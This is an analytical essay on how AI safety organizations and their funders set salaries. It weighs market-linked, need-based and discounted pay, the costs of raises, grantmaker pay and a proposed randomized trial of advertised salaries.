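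The letter is therefore some evidence against the idea that generous pay silences staff. But the number of signatures doesn't show how many staff agreed with it. Some who didn't sign may have disagreed, and others may have feared their managers or thought that letters achieve nothing. It would be more useful to compare the unvested equity of signatories with that of non-signatories in similar jobs. If staff with the most unvested equity were much less likely to sign, that would support the worry that high pay makes staff less independent, although they might also be managers who feel obliged to stay quiet.

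#### What is missing from individual cases

Newspapers report on researchers who give up a fortune to leave, but rarely on those who consider leaving and decide to wait for the next vesting date. Large companies also have more resignations to report. Suppose 10 of a lab's 5,000 employees resign on grounds of conscience in a year. At the same rate, a nonprofit with 50 staff would have one such resignation every ten years on average, so a decade without any would be almost no evidence that its staff were more content or more committed.

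Moves from safety organizations to labs are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of 50 researchers leave a low-paying nonprofit for labs in a year, compared with 4 of 50 at a better-paying one. Higher pay could explain the difference, but so could the first nonprofit employing mostly recent graduates, who change jobs often, or working on the topics labs need most. And if the better-paid researchers stay only because moving would raise their pay only slightly, fewer departures would not mean more commitment.

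A fair comparison would follow researchers who have similar experience and similar offers from labs but work at organizations that pay differently, and record what they worked on and whether they stayed. It would also need to include people who turned down a job at the nonprofit, because staff records would miss anyone deterred by the low salary.

### Lab employees who no longer need a high salary

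Many Anthropic employees will be able to sell most of their shares in spring 2027. A researcher with $5 million after tax could spend $200,000 a year for 25 years without earning anything. She could take a $150,000 job at a safety organization without hardship, and she may have the experience these organizations find hardest to recruit.

Her willingness to accept the lower salary would reveal less about her commitment than it would have before the listing. She still gives up whatever a lab would pay her, but an extra million matters less to someone who already has five. She might take the job because she is devoted to the work or because she is bored. Private wealth already makes low pay a less reliable test of commitment, and wealth on this scale could make it much less reliable.

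She might also keep some of her lab shares. If her new job involved testing that lab's models, a critical report could cost her money.

Some lab employees may help AI safety more by donating than by changing jobs. In a blog post cited in the Associated Press story, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the rise in value of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended donations. Nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety, and nonprofits are not counting on it immediately. Gifts from lab employees could let safety organizations pay higher salaries without relying on the labs for money. But a nonprofit that expected more gifts would have a financial stake in the labs' share prices, as the employees do.

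## Pay policies for safety organizations and funders

New donations would let some safety organizations pay more, but each would still need a rule for deciding how much. The main options differ in whom they attract, what they cost and how much they rely on screening.

| Policy | Who it tends to attract | What it costs | What screening has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the market | People with good outside options, committed or not | The highest salaries | Test for motivation, because the salary no longer does |
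| Fixed discount | People who value the job at that share of their market pay | Less, but still a lot for sought-after people | Establish what each person could earn |
| Discount that grows with the market salary | Junior people, and senior people who are very committed | Much less for the most expensive people | Find ability in a pool that has lost some of it |
| Floor set by need | Committed people, including some with families | Little per person, but hard to predict | Test for ability, and trust what people say they need |
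| Moderate salary with other benefits | People who value those benefits | Depends on the benefit | Less, if only committed people want the benefit |
| High pay with strict selection | A large pool of able people | High salaries, staff time and unfilled posts | Nearly everything |

### Tying pay to the market

An organization that wants to match market salaries first has to decide which market to compare itself with. *Ryan Kidd's quick takes* reports that MATS compared its salaries with commercial pay data, and that AI safety nonprofits of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR AI, paid differently for equivalent roles. Kidd suspects that differences in funding explain most of this variation. If he is right, a nonprofit that copies its peers' salaries may be setting its pay according to their budgets.

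Lightcone Infrastructure's stated policy was to pay "rates competitive with industry salary minus 30%", so someone who could make $450,000 in industry would get up to $315,000. Lightcone set pay this way because it doesn't think people should have to give up more than 30% of their salary to do this work.

In the simple model of applying, a person accepts 70% of her market pay only if she values the job's purpose at 30% of that pay or more. The minimum is $45,000 a year for someone who could earn $150,000, and $135,000 for someone who could earn $450,000. An individual discount therefore requires everyone to give up some pay, while a single salary of $315,000 would more than double the pay of the person who could earn $150,000.

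The rule's weakness is that someone has to estimate each person's market pay. Lightcone bases its estimates on previous earnings, job offers or the opinion of people with industry experience. This gives an employee who wants a raise a reason to collect offers from companies, as German professors did after their pay reform, and to choose projects that would attract such offers. Colleagues who do the same job may also earn very different amounts, which is hard to defend to those who earn less.

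Some critics of high salaries would increase the discount from market pay as a person's market salary rises. One suggested paying 80% of the market rate in general but about 60% to someone who could earn $200,000. That person would get about $120,000, the same as someone paid 80% of a $150,000 market salary. A nonprofit could avoid this overlap by applying the discount in bands, as income tax does. If it paid 80% of the first $150,000 of market salary and 40% of anything above it, someone who could earn $200,000 would get $140,000, and someone who could earn $500,000 would get $260,000.

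This saves the most money on the most expensive people, but those people also give up the most. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, a blog post prompted by interviews with senior people in AI assurance, criticizes nonprofits for already doing this unintentionally. They rarely offer bonuses or equity, which make up much of the pay of the best people in industry, so "the better you are, the less you earn in relative terms." The post suggests that the largest reasonable salary cut is about 50%, based on how much companies' pay varies with their size and how generously they pay, not on evidence about how many people would accept such a cut.

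### Paying what people need

AIM, a charity incubator that works mostly outside AI safety, has the most detailed published pay policy. Its *Public service announcement* describes the policy, which was introduced in 2026 and pays full-time staff in London between £40,000 and £90,000. Each employee works out a private budget, then proposes a salary and gives the main circumstances behind it. AIM does not negotiate or judge whether a need is valid, provided the figure fits the policy and AIM can afford it. Pay is meant to support "a modest, sustainable lifestyle" and does not depend on seniority, experience, performance or market rates.

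AIM used to pay nearly flat salaries of roughly £42,000 to £55,000. At least three times in 18 months, it failed to hire its preferred candidate because of a salary gap of about £5,000 a year. In an April 2026 staff survey, 47% said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 35% said they were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their salary didn't change. AIM still thinks low pay selected for people who care about the mission, but it concluded that low pay also "selects for people who can afford to care at these prices".

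AIM's staff requested salaries well below the ceiling, and the average salary rose by about £10,000. Almost everyone outside AIM who heard about the plan had predicted that staff would ask for the maximum. AIM points out that its existing staff were a favourable test of the policy, because people with higher needs were less likely to have joined or stayed under the old one. Future recruits' requests will show more about whether the policy depends on an unusually frugal staff.

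A £90,000 ceiling would still severely limit who would work for a safety organization. Paying according to need would make the job easier for a parent to take and remove some of the bias towards people with private means, but a researcher with an offer from a frontier lab would give up most of her pay whatever her needs. AIM took legal advice before paying people according to their circumstances, and other employers would need to do the same.

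Giving What We Can's *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits* defines need differently. The charity encourages people to give away part of their income, so it wants its own staff to be able to "comfortably donate 10% of their income" if they choose to. Its formula raises base pay by 10% with each promotion, adjusts half of it for the local cost of living, and adds up to £10,000 for experience. But the charity also pays a "competitive skills bonus" for a few jobs with very high market pay, such as software engineering, which suggests that even an employer that bases pay on need may have to consider market rates when it hires engineers.

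### Benefits other than money

An organization that pays moderate salaries loses fewer committed people if it offers something else they want. People debating pay have suggested budgets for training and mental health, time to learn new skills, and free meals. These benefits may help staff, but they also appeal to careerists, so they work much like a small raise.

*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* argues that experienced people won't leave a comfortable job without at least two years of secure funding and a position that looks like a step up, such as one with a $2 million budget and a team of five. It recommends offering both. Security should appeal to people with families, whether or not they are careerists. An impressive title is riskier because it is what people seeking advancement want.

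Freedom to choose projects and relief from fundraising fit the purpose better, for the reason Heyes gave about nurses and time with patients. The same blog post suggests another such benefit, a bonus that the employee directs to a charity of her choice. A $20,000 bonus would be worth $20,000 to someone who already planned to donate that much and little or nothing to someone who never gives, though the employer pays the same for both. It therefore raises the value of the job mainly for prosocial people. It would not identify those who care about AI safety in particular unless the organization limited the choice of charities.

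### High pay and a high bar

Coefficient Giving is an example of strict selection. In May 2026, lukeprog (2026), who runs one of its AI teams, appealed for applicants to those teams in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He wrote that Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds. More than 1,500 people had applied, according to a rejection email that one applicant later posted.

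Both statements can be true if few applicants meet the hiring bar. When commenters asked why Coefficient Giving doesn't hire the runner-up, lukeprog answered that it often finds too few people above its bar, and that managers have too little time to spend on weaker recruits. Several commenters thought the bar was too high, given his account of how much is lost when a post goes unfilled. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing how the people just below the bar would have performed.

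The rejection email listed what had helped candidates stand out, including previous exposure to AI safety or a related field and specific reasons for thinking the work important. This screens directly for mission motivation, which is probably better than judging people by the salary they will accept. But it favours insiders, as such questions usually do, and it took a lot of time, mostly from people who were not hired.

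### What a raise costs

Suppose a safety organization employs 20 people at $200,000 each and raises everyone's pay by 10%, to $220,000. If its labour supply elasticity is 2.15, as in the Mexican experiment, it can recruit 21.5% more people, for a team of about 24.3. Its payroll rises from $4 million to about $5.35 million. The extra $1.35 million comes to about $313,000 per added person, of which $220,000 is the new person's salary and $93,000 pays for raises to existing staff.

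The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The table repeats the calculation with 1.07, the Mexican estimate assuming the higher salary did not attract more applicants, and with 3.86, an estimate for nurses at individual hospitals. The table's lowest value is invented.

| Elasticity | Team after the raise | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.0 | $620,000 |
| 1.07 | 22.1 | $407,000 |
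| 2.15 | 24.3 | $313,000 |
| 3.86 | 27.7 | $272,000 |

None of these elasticities comes from a market like the one for AI researchers. The Mexican posts were temporary, and most applicants were unemployed, so their alternative was having no job. A researcher whose lab offer is $200,000 higher may ignore an extra $20,000 and become interested only once the gap falls to what she is willing to give up. The number of recruits could therefore stay flat over several raises and then jump. The elasticity also counts everyone who would take the job, including people the organization wouldn't want to hire.

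The $313,000 figure also applies only once the whole team has had time to grow. If the organization hires five people a year, the raise brings in about one extra person in the first year, but the organization pays all its staff the higher salary. That extra person then costs about $685,000. The cost is lower if the raise also keeps someone who would have left.

#### When money is scarce and when people are

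If the organization cannot raise more than $4 million, the higher salary means a smaller team. It can afford only 18.2 people at $220,000, so each must achieve 10% more than before to keep the total the same. A raise that attracts only slightly better researchers would not be worth it. AIM says it was frugal for so long because, for most of its history, funding was the main limit on what its charities could do.

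If the organization has money but cannot find suitable people, it should instead compare the cost of one more researcher with what she would achieve and with the next best use of the money. An added hire at $313,000 may be worth the money even if she is no better than her colleagues. AIM now also accepts this side of the argument, writing that "a salary that nobody suitable will accept buys no value at all."

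AIM missed three preferred candidates over 18 months. Paying each of its 20 or so staff an extra £5,000 a year would have cost around £150,000 over that period. If this had secured all three candidates, it would have cost £50,000 for each, on top of their salaries. If AIM hired other people instead, the extra money would have bought only the difference between its first and second choices. Paying more only to those who need it is cheaper, provided they are the people who would otherwise decline.

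### What funders allow grantees to pay

Most nonprofits can pay only what their funders will support. Two funders of AI research have published guidance on salaries, and neither sets a maximum.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for people who want to start AI safety organizations, says clearly that they can pay competitive salaries. It calls talent "the most important constraint to impact" and says budgets should let new organizations compete for top people. Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, and $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization over 18 to 36 months. The launch grants mostly meet the two-year horizon that experienced recruits reportedly want, but the development grants do not.

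*Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's terms for a funding round that has since closed, allowed grants to cover research staff for up to two years. The foundation set no upper limit on requests but warned that it regularly rejects proposals that cost too much for what they are likely to achieve. Its median grant up to then was close to £150,000. A two-year project of that size would have about £75,000 a year for salaries, computing and everything else. A funder can thus limit pay through the size of its grants without mentioning salaries.

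Overhead rules can also limit how much of a pay rise a grant covers. The foundation allowed indirect costs of up to 10% of direct costs, so a project with £100,000 in direct costs could claim another £10,000. An organization that raises pay for its managers, recruiters and finance staff along with its researchers may have to fund most of the non-research raises from other sources.

US law sets a looser limit, under which charities that pay more than "reasonable" compensation risk losing their tax status. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* notes that charities paying very high salaries therefore need records of what comparable employers pay. It describes this as extra paperwork rather than a serious obstacle, and cites several large foundations that pay their senior staff generously.

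#### Stipends for independent researchers

Some researchers work alone on grants, with no employer to supervise them. According to one answer to the forum question *Are funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund willing to give*, a funder can pay these researchers too little or too much. If it pays only enough to live on, it gets more applications from people who could not find work in industry. If it matches industry pay but has an easier application process, it attracts people whom companies turned down and who have no particular interest in the cause. The answer gives a 2021 grant of $50,000 for six months to a well-known independent researcher as an example of a middle course.

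The second danger is greater for stipends than for salaries. An employer sees a new researcher's work every week and can let her go, while a funder may see nothing until the final report. Funders that offer high stipends therefore need to screen applicants more strictly or pay in stages.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's terms included a separate early-career track, open to junior independent researchers, with a budget of up to £100,000 over at most a year. That budget has to cover the whole project, and researchers without an employer usually pay for their own insurance and pension. AIM now pays people on its charity-founding programme according to need. It replaced a standard £1,900 a month with amounts that participants choose, normally between $2,000 and $5,000, and more for those with greater needs.

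#### When grantees bid for the same people

A raise that makes sense for one nonprofit can waste its funder's money. Suppose a researcher earns $150,000 at one grantee, another grantee of the same funder offers her $180,000, and the first keeps her by raising her salary to $200,000. The funder now pays $50,000 more a year for her to do the same work. It benefits only if the higher salary also keeps her from leaving for a company or attracts others into the field.

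In the earlier cost example, suppose half of the 4.3 added people come from other safety nonprofits, which leave those posts unfilled and save $200,000 on each. The field then gains about 2.15 people at about $426,000 each. If those nonprofits raise their own pay to stop losing staff, the cost is higher still.

*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* proposes that grantmakers agree on a salary formula for the organizations they fund. This would stop grantees from outbidding each other, but it would not bind frontier labs, so if the formula were set too low, labs would hire the people both they and nonprofits wanted. Many countries also ban agreements between employers to fix pay, and funders would need to check that a shared formula did not count as one. A funder could get some of the benefit with less risk by telling grantees what similar jobs pay, letting them set their own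 salaries, and asking for a reason when one grantee hires from another at a much higher salary.

Funders can also pay to find people without raising anyone's salary. Coefficient Giving's *We want the world's top talent at the helm* offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Funders pay a bounty only when a referral brings in someone new, whereas a general raise also goes to existing employees.

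#### Pay for grantmakers

Funders compete for staff too. One Coefficient Giving job advert lists baseline pay of about $194,000 for a Program Officer and $215,000 for a Senior Program Officer. Its 2026 recruitment round offered up to $319,500 for the senior role. The OpenAI Foundation lists a base salary of $220,000 to $300,000 for its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* role.

The case for paying grantmakers well rests on how much money each one directs. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates, with low confidence, that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. He worked at Coefficient Giving until March 2026 and says he regularly saw good proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. According to lukeprog, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first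 year. He adds that when a strong candidate declines an offer, the post often stays empty and the money goes ungranted for another year. If that delay wasted even 5% of $30 million, the loss would be $1.5 million, far more than any plausible raise.

Commenters on lukeprog's post questioned whether grantmakers are so scarce. One calculated that there was already about one grantmaker for every 28 people working on AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander named five established organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million and should need little investigation. In reply, lukeprog said that such organizations may want other funders or may be waiting for a review, and that new staff would spend most of their time starting new projects. He did not say how often candidates turned down offers because of pay. If the shortage is of managers to train new recruits, a higher starting salary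 won't fix it.

A funder that pays well can also draw staff away from the organizations it supports. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* criticizes foundations for giving their own staff secure jobs and competitive salaries without funding grantees to do the same. It suggests that funders ask what a team would need to compete with them for top talent. Someone raised a similar worry about AIM, whose founders often cannot pay themselves £90,000 from their first grants. AIM replied that few people want both founder and staff jobs, and that only 4 of its more than 20 staff had founded charities through its programme. The overlap may be larger in AI safety, since Hazell particularly urges people with technical safety skills to consider grantmaking.

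### How to test a pay policy

Safety organizations could replace some of this guesswork with an experiment. Suppose several of them together have 40 similar research posts to fill. They pair the posts by topic and seniority, then toss a coin to decide which advert in each pair says "at least $150,000" and which says "at least $200,000". They pay every recruit at least $200,000, so both adverts are true, and differences between the two groups of recruits cannot come from their actual pay.

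Assessors should not know which advert a candidate saw. An administrator would remove any mention of salary from applications, and interviewers would leave pay until the offer. Assessors would score ability with the same work test for everyone, and judge motivation by candidates' past conduct and by asking them which problem they would work on and why. The organizations would record which candidates declined an offer and what they did instead.

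After one and two years, outside researchers would rate each recruit's work and choice of research questions, again without knowing about the adverts. The study would also track who had left and whether they went to a lab, a nonprofit or elsewhere.

#### Too few people

The experiment could provide useful evidence about applicants. A common rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations requires about 16/*d*² people in each group. If each post attracted 50 applicants, there would be 1,000 in each group. But people who apply for the same post tend to resemble each other. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the 1,000 would provide as much information as about 290 unrelated people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. The difference in reasoning scores in Mexico was slightly smaller, at 0.19.

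The study would provide much less evidence about the people hired. With 20 in each group, it would probably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is larger than anyone expects the advertised salary to produce. Detecting a difference in retention, such as 30% of one group leaving within a year compared with 20% of the other, would require even more people. It would take about 300 recruits in each group, or 600 in total, nearly as many people as technical AI safety organizations employed full-time in 2025. Results on hires would therefore have to be collected over many years, with the same measures used each time.

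#### Fairness to applicants

A candidate who needs $180,000 to support her family might not apply after seeing the lower figure, even though the job would have paid her $200,000. The organizers could reduce this harm by choosing figures that are closer together, but that would make any effect harder to detect. Some places, including California and New York, require adverts to show a realistic pay range, which might rule out the design. Paying two recruits different salaries for the same work would be worse, and could break equal-pay laws.

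AI safety is a small field, so applicants would notice if an experiment advertised two similar jobs at different salaries. They might apply only for the better-paid one or lose trust in both employers. Spacing the adverts several months apart would help, as long as the order of the salaries was still random. An outside ethics panel should approve the experiment, and the organizers should publish in advance what they will measure, so that nobody can pick the most convenient result afterwards.

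A large funder is in the best position to organize a trial of higher salaries, because it supports many employers and could cover the cost. An organization with two vacancies a year cannot run its own trial, but it can ask everyone who declines an offer what they chose instead and what salary would have changed their mind. It can also ask staff, anonymously, whether they can afford to stay.
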